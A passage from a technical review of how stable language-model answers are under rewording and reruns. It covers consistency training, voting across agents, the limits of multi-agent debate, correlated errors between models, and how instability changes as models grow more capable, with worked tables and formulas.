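Near temperature zero, most of the disagreement came from differences in wording. At 0.7, rerunning the same instructions produced as much disagreement as rewording had, so one run per wording at that temperature would reveal little about the effect of wording.

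Subasic and colleagues also combined the grades from five wordings, which takes five times as much computation as using one. A selective version kept 86% of the improvement in robustness with only about twice the computation of one wording. Robustness here means how stable the grades are, not whether they are right.

### Training a model to answer every wording alike

Pooling and checking add a cost to every question. Training can instead make the model less sensitive to wording in the first place. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, do this without known answers:

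1. The model answers each training question under 4 to 15 prompt templates.
2. If more than half the templates produce the same answer, that answer becomes the training target. Otherwise, the method skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of the target under every template, and moves the less confident templates towards the more confident ones.

In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 11 sets of language questions, the method raised agreement, the probability that two random templates give the same answer, by 11.6 points on average. It raised the F1 score, a measure of correctness from 0 to 100, by an average of 8.9 points. Both changes varied widely between tests.

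| Test | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **HellaSwag** (how a passage continues) | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| **ANLI, round 3** (whether one text implies another) | 52.8% → 68.7% | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| **WSC** (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| **WiC** (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On HellaSwag, the majority answer was a reliable enough training target for correctness to rise with agreement. On the last two tests, agreement rose slightly but correctness fell slightly. Hejabi and colleagues attribute such results to an unreliable consensus and acknowledge that the majority may be wrong.

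The four-wording examples show how the damage can happen. If the correct answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 under the four wordings, two wordings favour each answer, so the method skips the question. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, three wordings favour the wrong answer, and training pushes the model towards that answer on the fourth.

Known answers reduce this danger but don't remove it. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions paired with paraphrases. The training taught each model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fitted. Choi's measure of consistency takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over three wordings of a question, averages it over all questions, and converts the result to a logarithmic scale:

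$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation})$$

A higher score means more consistent accuracy. On general knowledge, all three models became more consistent and more accurate. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, which means the average standard deviation fell from about 26 to 20 percentage points. But its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

Even the gain in consistency may be partly an artefact for Llama 3.1 8B. Choi built the test from questions that this model had answered inconsistently before training, so almost any change to it would make it look more consistent on them. A model can also do well on the measure by repeating wrong answers. Before training, Mistral 7B was more consistent than Llama on the maths questions, with a score of 2.728, but it was right only 34.4% of the time.

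The robot study has a stronger design. Li and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA on paraphrased instructions paired with the correct movements, and a second copy for just as long on the original instructions alone. Paraphrasing an instruction lowered the second copy's success rate by 32 points. The copy trained on paraphrases did two points better with a paraphrase than with the original instruction, a difference small enough to be chance. The benefit extended to phrasings withheld from training.

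A robot that ignores its instructions behaves the same under every wording, so consistency scores would miss the failure. To check for this, they gave the retrained model the instruction for a different task. It completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, so it was still following the instructions.

Once the model had learned to treat paraphrases alike, voting over them was harmless but brought no measurable gain. Consistency training also makes comparing wordings less useful for detecting errors, because the model may have learned to give the same wrong answer to every wording.

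## Pooling answers from several agents or models

If a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, a vote across those answers will also be wrong. Other agents or models can correct the error only if they don't make it too. In research on group answers, an "agent" is usually one instance of a language model with its own prompt, even if it takes no actions.

### What the members of a group share

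A group may contain copies of one model, one model in different roles, or different models. Copies that don't receive one another's answers are equivalent to repeated runs of the model. The system prompt sets the roles, for example by telling one agent to answer as a mathematician and another as a lawyer.

| Source of error | Copies of one model | One model in different roles | Different models |
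|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording of the question** | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| **Gaps and biases from training** | Shared | Shared | Partly shared |
| **System prompt** | Shared | Different | Usually shared |
| **Random choice of tokens** | Separate | Separate | Separate |

A misleading phrase in the question reaches every member of all three groups unless each member gets its own paraphrase. Different models share some gaps and biases because their developers train them on overlapping text.

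Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose instead that all three give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions, and their errors are independent on the rest. To average 70% overall, each must be right 87.5% of the time on the remaining questions. The vote is then right on 95.7% of those, which is 76.6% of all questions.

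| | 3 agents | 15 agents | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 78.4% | 95.0% | 100% |
| **Same wrong answer on 20% of questions** | 76.6% | 80.0% | 80% |

With three agents, the shared errors lower accuracy by less than two points, which a small test would miss, but they make unanimity a much less reliable sign of correctness. When three independent agents all agree, they are right 93% of the time. With the shared errors, unanimous answers are right only 73% of the time, barely more often than one agent alone.

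### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors among more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| **71 models, four options per question** | 60% | 33% |
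| **349 models, up to ten options** | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, two from the same company matched about 2 points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. Among the 349 models, sharing a company or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy.

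Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Faulty questions may explain part of the pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and traced some of the near-unanimous "errors" to flaws in the test. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

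Newer models still share errors. Ding's small comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

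The 15 models averaged only 74.6% accuracy, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true compared with the best model, but voting would be a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best. If 15 models with that average accuracy erred independently, their vote would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors substantially lowered the vote's accuracy.

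At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore not evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answer. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test. Several questions depended on a document the models never received, and one option read "thirty percent (10%)".

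### Debate from round to round

Debate gives agents a chance to correct errors, which voting does not. Debate did better than voting in the original 2023 experiments by Du and colleagues, which used the ChatGPT of the time.

| | One agent | Vote of three | Debate of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| **GSM8K** | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote could not have done. However, the debate generated at least twice as many answers as the vote, and the GSM8K difference is about as large as the margins of error. Later studies gave both methods similar resources and examined what happens in each round.

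Most of the improvement from debate comes when the agents first read one another's answers. For *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 debates and comparison runs with 23 open-weight models. In ten groups of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before debate to 87.2% after one round, then stayed flat for three more rounds.

Many agents switch answers before they write any new reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with reflection, in which agents reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing other agents' answers. The researchers interrupted agents at the start of a new response and made them choose an option immediately. The table covers only agents that went on to change their answer, and shows how often the immediate choice matched the new one.

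| | After reading other agents | In reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | 48.5% | 12.6% |

The reasoning an agent writes after such a change often justifies a choice it has already made. The change can still be good, because the agent may have read a better argument.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates between ten copies of a small model and found that agents adopted the group's most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. The agents had little besides the answers to go on, because the researchers cut each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before sharing it.

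Batra and colleagues estimate that after long debates, three agents provide about as much information as one independent agent. Debate improved accuracy over a vote by about one percentage point for two of their models and by less for the third, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. An agreement threshold calibrated on separate runs is therefore too lenient for answers from a debate.

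### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate by itself does not make agents more likely to be right. In their mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it, including itself.

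Let $A$ be an agent's total weight, $p$ the share of it on the right answer, and $n$ the number of answers the agent reads. If the agents are equally likely to be right, $np$ of those answers are right on average, so the expected new share is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. On average, 2.1 of their three answers are right, so adding the answers to the starting weights gives an expected share of 9.1/13 for the right answer, which is still 70%. One debate can raise the share to 10/13 (77%) or lower it to 7/13 (54%), but over many debates the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

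Under these assumptions, debating until everyone agrees is less accurate than voting at the start. If the agents' average accuracy stays at 70% and they all end up with the same answer, the group is right 70% of the time, whereas a vote over their first answers would have been right 78.4% of the time.

The argument assumes that an agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average, which is natural for copies of one model. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. The second assumption is more doubtful, since the point of a debate is to exchange reasoning.

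Agents may also follow the majority more strongly than they do in the model. An agent that always switched to the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, but the group would not improve, because its first vote was already right 78.4% of the time. Many agents can therefore correct themselves during a debate without making the group more accurate than a vote on their first answers.

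Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. They tried three patterns of communication and three lengths of debate. The table shows average accuracy.

| | One agent | Vote over first answers | Best of nine debate set-ups | Full debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

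The vote beat debate with five answers per question, while even the shortest debates generated 15. For Qwen, though, the vote's advantage comes entirely from the simple arithmetic test. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and the best debate 73.4%. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and a single agent 81%, but a full debate scored only 67% after three rounds. Neutral mixing of answers would not cause such a drop, so debate made the answers worse on this test.

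They also tried rules that pull agents towards the majority answer. For Qwen, these rules raised the two-round debate's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using nine answers for each. In the debate, three agents each answered in three rounds, while the vote counted the answers from nine separate runs of the same model. The averages cover all 23 models.

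| | One run | Debate | Vote over nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| **MMLU** | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| **CommonsenseQA** (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single run but not the vote, and it did significantly worse than the vote on CommonsenseQA. It also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because every agent reread the others' answers each round.

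### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, set out what a debate must do to beat a vote over its own first answers. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, $H$ the share on which it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $N$ the share on which no agent is right. Then

$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V L$$

where $R$ and $I$ are the rates at which the debate corrects the two kinds of wrong vote, and $L$ is the rate at which it spoils right ones. Suppose $V$ is 70%, $H$ is 10% and $N$ is 20%. A debate that corrects 40% of the $H$ cases and 5% of the $N$ cases, and spoils 3% of the right votes, gains 2.9 points. If it spoils 8% instead, it loses 0.6 points. Because the vote is usually right, a small rate of damage can cancel a high rate of rescue.

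A correct minority can persuade the other agents only if they respond to the quality of an argument, and there is evidence that they do. Zhao and colleagues took real debates that included both right and wrong answers, removed every stated answer from the agents' reasoning, and showed what remained to another agent. Correct reasoning moved that agent further towards the right answer than equally long wrong reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions tested. This contradicts the assumption that agents only count answers.

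Their comparison of debate with voting is less reliable. With a similar amount of computation, an ordinary debate between four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 runs. For OLMo3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. But 2.5 of Qwen's 3.2 points come from one set of 60 moral questions, on which accuracy was 30% with voting and 50% with debate. OLMo did better with debate on four of the tests and worse on the other four.

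They also built groups from slightly altered copies of a model, chosen to be right on different questions. Over five repetitions, these groups scored 1 to 2 points higher than ordinary debating groups. When they applied the same final decision step to each round's answers, accuracy rose from 76.5% on the first answers to 78.5% after three rounds. Interaction therefore helped these groups, though the later rounds also used more computation.

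The theory is also unsettled. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale argument with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote under certain conditions. Their proof treats agents as inferring an underlying concept instead of adding up answers. In practice, the average effect of debate is often small because large gains and losses offset each other. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports many wins and losses for debate, but only a slight net advantage over voting.

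### What happens to correct minorities

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed groups of agents through 7,300 tasks. The table shows how the first majority's answer compared with the final answer, as a share of debates on six question sets.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First majority right** | 35.0% | 3.6% |
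| **First majority wrong** | 20.7% | 40.6% |

In the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, about two thirds of wrong majorities stayed wrong. Agents that started in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. Pitre and colleagues stress how often the minority lost, but a majority vote on the initial answers would have rejected the correct answer every time.

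The debates also corrected a wrong majority far more often than they overturned a right one. Persuasion may not explain all of these corrections. Only 7% of first-round majorities on the medical questions were right, which is so low that many first rounds may have produced no usable answer. On ethical judgments, however, only 3.3% of debates corrected a wrong majority, while 12.3% overturned a right one.

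They then classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates. The most common problem, in 95% of them, was a failure to recover from an error, which is close to saying that the debate failed. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes.

A model acting as judge may not be able to tell when the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* by He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions. After debate, they were split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. A perfect judge would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. GPT-4o judged the splits after reading the full debates. It correctly overturned 70 majorities but wrongly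 overturned 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

A small statistical classifier did better, making 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones, for a gain of 1.7 points. It used signals such as how often agents endorsed each side and whether the minority held its position. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since the researchers chose a separate threshold for each question set using the same questions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all the sets, the best gain was 1.1 points.

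### Different roles and mixed panels

In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, giving copies of a model different personas did not make their errors usefully different. Groups with personas scored lower than groups without them. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, and more varied ones lowered it somewhat less. The personas were deliberately extreme, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from sensible roles. Choi and colleagues found that, with roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

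Mixing models was more useful, but the benefit came from voting rather than debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 groups of three different models. Debate scored 88.4%, while a vote over the same number of answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Still, the mixed groups overturned wrong majorities 64% of the time, compared with 43% for groups of copies of one model.

Some groups that mixed weak and middling models scored at least ten points higher than their best member. But the group gave many answers and the best member was run only once, so part of the gain would come from voting alone. A fairer comparison is with a vote over nine runs of the best member. Groups of only strong models averaged 93.7% and groups of weak models averaged 75.6%, so the choice of members mattered much more than whether they debated.

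New information may change more answers than new members do. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents changed their chosen option in only about 4% to 5% of turns, whether or not the group mixed model families. The paper suggests giving members different information or tools but does not test this. Some support comes from the work on communication failures, where letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

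### Testing a group's stability

A debate between ten agents produces one group answer. Ten matching votes at the end are therefore one observation, and measuring stability means rerunning the whole group from the beginning, again on questions with known answers:

1. Run the whole group several times on each question in fresh conversations, and record both the first answers and the final ones.
2. Reword the question for every member at once, and run the whole group at least twice on each wording.
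3. Compare how often the group's answer changes between reruns and between wordings.
4. Measure how often unanimous final answers are wrong.

The second step matters because pooling can hide the effect of wording. Suppose three copies of a model vote on the earlier question, which the model answers correctly with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the wording.

| How often two answers differ | One agent | Vote of three copies |
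|---|---|---|
| **Same wording** | 31% | 19% |
| **Wordings chosen at random** | 50% | 50% |

If a debate makes the copies agree more often without making them more accurate, it could hide the effect of wording in the same way.

Published figures on the stability of debates mostly measure variation between reruns. *MADIAVE* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied between runs when models inferred unstated product features. One round of debate slightly reduced the relative variation for three stronger models and increased it for a weaker one. Changes in individual answers may have cancelled out, since these figures track only overall accuracy.

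The group should also be compared with three baselines. The first is a vote over its own first answers, which are already recorded and show which answers the debate corrected or made wrong. The second is a plain vote with the same token budget as the debate. If all tokens count equally, the nine-answer debates of Ferreira and colleagues use as many as a vote over about 30 runs. The third is the best single model with the same budget, used for several runs or for longer reasoning. To keep that comparison fair, researchers should choose the best model using questions that are not in the test.

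Long debates can also fail because the transcript grows each round until it fills the amount of text a model can process. The agents then return empty answers, which a grading program marks as wrong, so the failure looks like bad judgment. In one test of Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, increasing the limit from about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens raised accuracy from 24% to 82%. Debates between copies of the same model appeared to score 1.8 points below voting before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this problem, and the difference was less than 0.1 points afterwards.

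## How instability changes as models become more capable

Stronger models usually change fewer of their answers, but much of this testing is still necessary. They may be no steadier on questions where they are still uncertain, and their remaining errors may be more alike, which would make voting less useful.

### The ceiling effect

Stability tends to rise with accuracy even if nothing else about the model improves. If a model's average accuracy is $s$, the total variance in the correctness of its answers is $s(1-s)$. Question difficulty, wording and chance all contribute to this total, so wording and chance together cannot exceed it. The limit is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%, so two runs of the same question can differ in correctness up to 50% of the time at 50% accuracy, but at most 9.5% of the time at 95%.

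The table shows two invented models.

| | Questions always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Accuracy | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| **Stronger model** | 93% | 4% | 3% | 95% | 2% |

The stronger model looks ten times as stable as the weaker one because it is uncertain about a tenth as many questions, but on those questions it is just as unstable.

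Real data show the same effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. The table shows how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and how often this would happen if the model's errors fell on random questions each time. The last two columns are calculated from Ku's figures.

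| | Accuracy | Results that changed | Expected from random errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 98.8% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 98.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 24% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 97.9% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 97.7% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 50% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 97.2% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 55% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 93.2% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 49% |
| **R1 Distill Llama 8B** | 63.2% | 25.0% | 46.5% | 54% |
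| **R1 Distill 7B** | 56.7% | 29.7% | 49.0% | 61% |

DeepSeek-R1 changed about a tenth as many results as R1 Distill Llama 8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but the two were about equally unstable relative to how often each was wrong. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were more stable than the ceiling effect alone would explain, but their figures are based on only five, seven and eleven changed results, respectively. Each order was run only once, so the changes include chance as well as any effect of shuffling.

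A limit on scores can also create a link between quality and stability within one model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had Alibaba's Qwen-plus respond to 12,000 instructions, each in its original form and ten rewritten ones. Another model scored all 132,000 responses from 1 to 100. Across the instructions, the mean score and the standard deviation over the eleven versions followed the line

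$$\text{mean} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.70. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but they tested only one answering model, so it doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

A ceiling on scores would also produce a line close to this one. Suppose most responses score near a top mark of about 94, with a tail of worse ones. In the simplest such distribution, the exponential, the average shortfall from the top mark equals the standard deviation, which would give a slope of −1. A low average then goes with a large spread because there is more room below the top mark than above it. Some of the rewritten versions also added irrelevant background, vague terms or typos, so the spread doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone.

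### Wording effects in larger models

Three studies compare weaker and stronger models directly, with conflicting results. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that sensitivity falls as models get larger. Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, found a fall followed by a partial rise. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found no general trend.

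| Test and measure | Models | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice questions:** change in the model's internal use of the words, from 0 to 2 | Mistral 7B v0.3 (most sensitive of 50) | 1.752 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct (least sensitive) | 1.268 |
| **Writing graphs to order:** standard deviation of quality over four prompting methods | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 | 0.022–0.027 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.007–0.008 |
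| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 122B and 397B | 0.015–0.018 |
| **Questions about images:** gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 48 formats | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 32B | 9.1 → 2.7 points |
| | Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 3.9 → 5.9 points |
| | GPT-5.2, nano → mini | 4.2 → 4.2 points |

Qin and colleagues looked inside the calculation instead of counting changed answers. They masked different sets of words in a question and used the results to split the model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together contribute the meaning "beginner", which neither word has by itself. The researchers then made small formatting changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and compared each important contribution before ($I$) and after ($I'$):

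$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

The measure is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Within a series of models, its average fell as size increased. The ceiling effect on accuracy doesn't directly explain the drop, because the underlying scores are log-odds, which have no upper limit.

The improvement was limited, however. The best average of the 50, 1.268, is equivalent to every contribution changing by a factor of about 4.5. Larger models were more stable mainly on combinations of a few words, while combinations involving most of the question remained unstable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

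*GraphInstruct* tests whether models can write out networks of points and links that match a description, such as "a tree with 10 nodes". Wei and colleagues fitted a line to results from 11 models and found that the spread between four prompting methods fell as quality rose. But quality explained only 40% of the variation, and the 95% interval for the slope, −0.135 to +0.002, just includes zero. The methods weren't paraphrases, because they differed in whether the prompt included solved examples and whether it included an instruction to reason step by step.

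The low figures for the middle group also come from two models that Wei and colleagues singled out as stable. Adding worked reasoning examples raised the score of Qwen3.5 35B, a model in the same quality tier, by 0.052. Its scores across the four methods must therefore span at least that much, a wider range than for any of the three top models. The dip in the middle may depend on which models represent the tier.

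Rosenthal and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the option labels, the punctuation after them and the separators between options. They switched off random sampling and controlled for option order. Their results were mixed. From the smaller to the larger model, Qwen's gap shrank by 70% and Gemma's grew by half. The ceiling effect doesn't explain this, because accuracy rose from 77% to 81% for Qwen and from 34% to 45% for Gemma, which would barely change the room for variation. With only two sizes per family and one set of questions, these figures can't establish a trend for either family.

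Part of the problem is how the tokenizer splits text. It may turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model must give as its answer, never appears in the prompt. Models often did worse when this happened. Making a model larger doesn't change how its text is split.

Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in a rating scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B, on rating texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as running it from −2 to +2 instead of 1 to 5, moved about 20% of texts between low, middle and high ratings. Some of these moves are unavoidable, because a mildly negative review has no exact place on a three-point scale. All five models ran at their lowest reasoning level, and more reasoning reduced the effect in some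 open models.

Results for larger recent models also depend on the kind of change made to the prompt. The paraphrases in ProtectionBench caused no reliable shift, but the typos in Brittlebench still lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by several points.

### Whether the remaining errors are more alike

A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the vote can correct them only if they scatter. Althoubi measured this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

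$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight runs give the right answer, four say 12, one says 15 and one says 20. The six wrong answers are split 4, 1, 1, so

$$C = \frac{4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 1 \times 0}{6 \times 5} = 0.4$$

The answer 12 wins the vote by four to two. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would be 0 and the correct answer would have won with two votes.

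Half of Althoubi's 74,944 runs came from the two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The table shows the effect of switching reasoning on in each test. A vote is "at risk" if fewer than half the runs are right.

| Test | Wrong answers match, 8B | Wrong answers match, 32B | Vote at risk, 8B | Vote at risk, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
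| **AIME** | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| **AMC** (maths competition) | 22% → 25% | 16% → 59% | 30% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| **GPQA Diamond** | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often and fewer votes were at risk. The share of votes at risk fell by a factor of 2.7 on average, but by only 1.4 to 1.6 on the two multiple-choice tests.

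Reasoning also changes which questions the index covers, because the index only includes questions with at least two wrong answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such questions without reasoning but only 25 with it, and those 25 may have been unusually misleading. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both versions got wrong at least twice. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

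The study's count of distinct answers is weaker evidence. The 8B model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without it, but a model that makes fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

When wrong runs give the same answer, a correct minority should be less likely to win the vote. On questions where some runs were right but fewer than half, the vote was correct 9.8% of the time for the four models with reasoning and 14.4% of the time for the four without. Too few questions fell into this group to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

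Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to accuracy, though still a useful one. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability that a right answer had higher agreement than a wrong one fell from 0.952 without reasoning to 0.918 with it. On the other four tests combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805.

Giving confident runs more weight didn't solve the problem. It did significantly better than a plain vote in only five of Althoubi's 280 comparisons before correction for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce up to about 14 such results.

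High confidence can even count against an answer. In Althoubi's formula, which combined six signals for the 8B model, a high probability at the answer token counted in an answer's favour when the model answered without reasoning, but against it when the model reasoned first. As in Bahuguna's tests, the reasoning had probably determined the answer before that token. The formula also did no better than agreement alone on tests that Althoubi hadn't used to fit it.

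These results concern reasoning, which is only one way to make a model more capable. Model size had a different effect in the same data. The 32B model's wrong answers matched less often than the 8B model's on all five tests without reasoning, and on three of the five with it.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make about as many errors that appear in every run as smaller models do, but far fewer that vary between runs. Repeated errors then make up a larger share of all errors. That share can grow because the larger model correctly answers questions on which the smaller model's answers varied, even if its wrong answers to any particular question are no more alike.

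Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy, as in Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with its smaller versions.

### How much of the error is chance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to contradict Althoubi. They found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. Their measure splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

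Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. If a model always picks the same wrong option, the share is 0.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. On GPQA and MMLU, each run also had different solved examples in its prompt, so the variance includes some effect of the prompt as well as sampling. The variance share was higher on questions that needed longer reasoning and on programming tasks that needed more actions.

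Harder questions usually take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When Hägele and colleagues split each GPQA question's runs by length, the longer half had a clearly higher variance share despite similar accuracy. Yet instructing models to reason for longer slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a run is going wrong rather than the cause.

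This measure and the collision index can move in opposite directions. Suppose each run gives one answer, the model is wrong with probability $e$, and two wrong answers match with probability $C$. If error is the squared distance from the right answer, the total error is $2e$ and the variance is $2e - e^2(1+C)$, so

$$\text{variance share} = 1 - \frac{e(1+C)}{2}$$

The variance share falls when a model's errors match more often, but rises when the model makes fewer errors. The table shows a hypothetical four-option question before and after a model improves.

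| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 20% | 60% |
| **Wrong options** | 40%, 20%, 20% | 40%, 0%, 0% |
| **Two wrong answers match** | 37.5% | 100% |
| **Variance share of error** | 45% | 60% |

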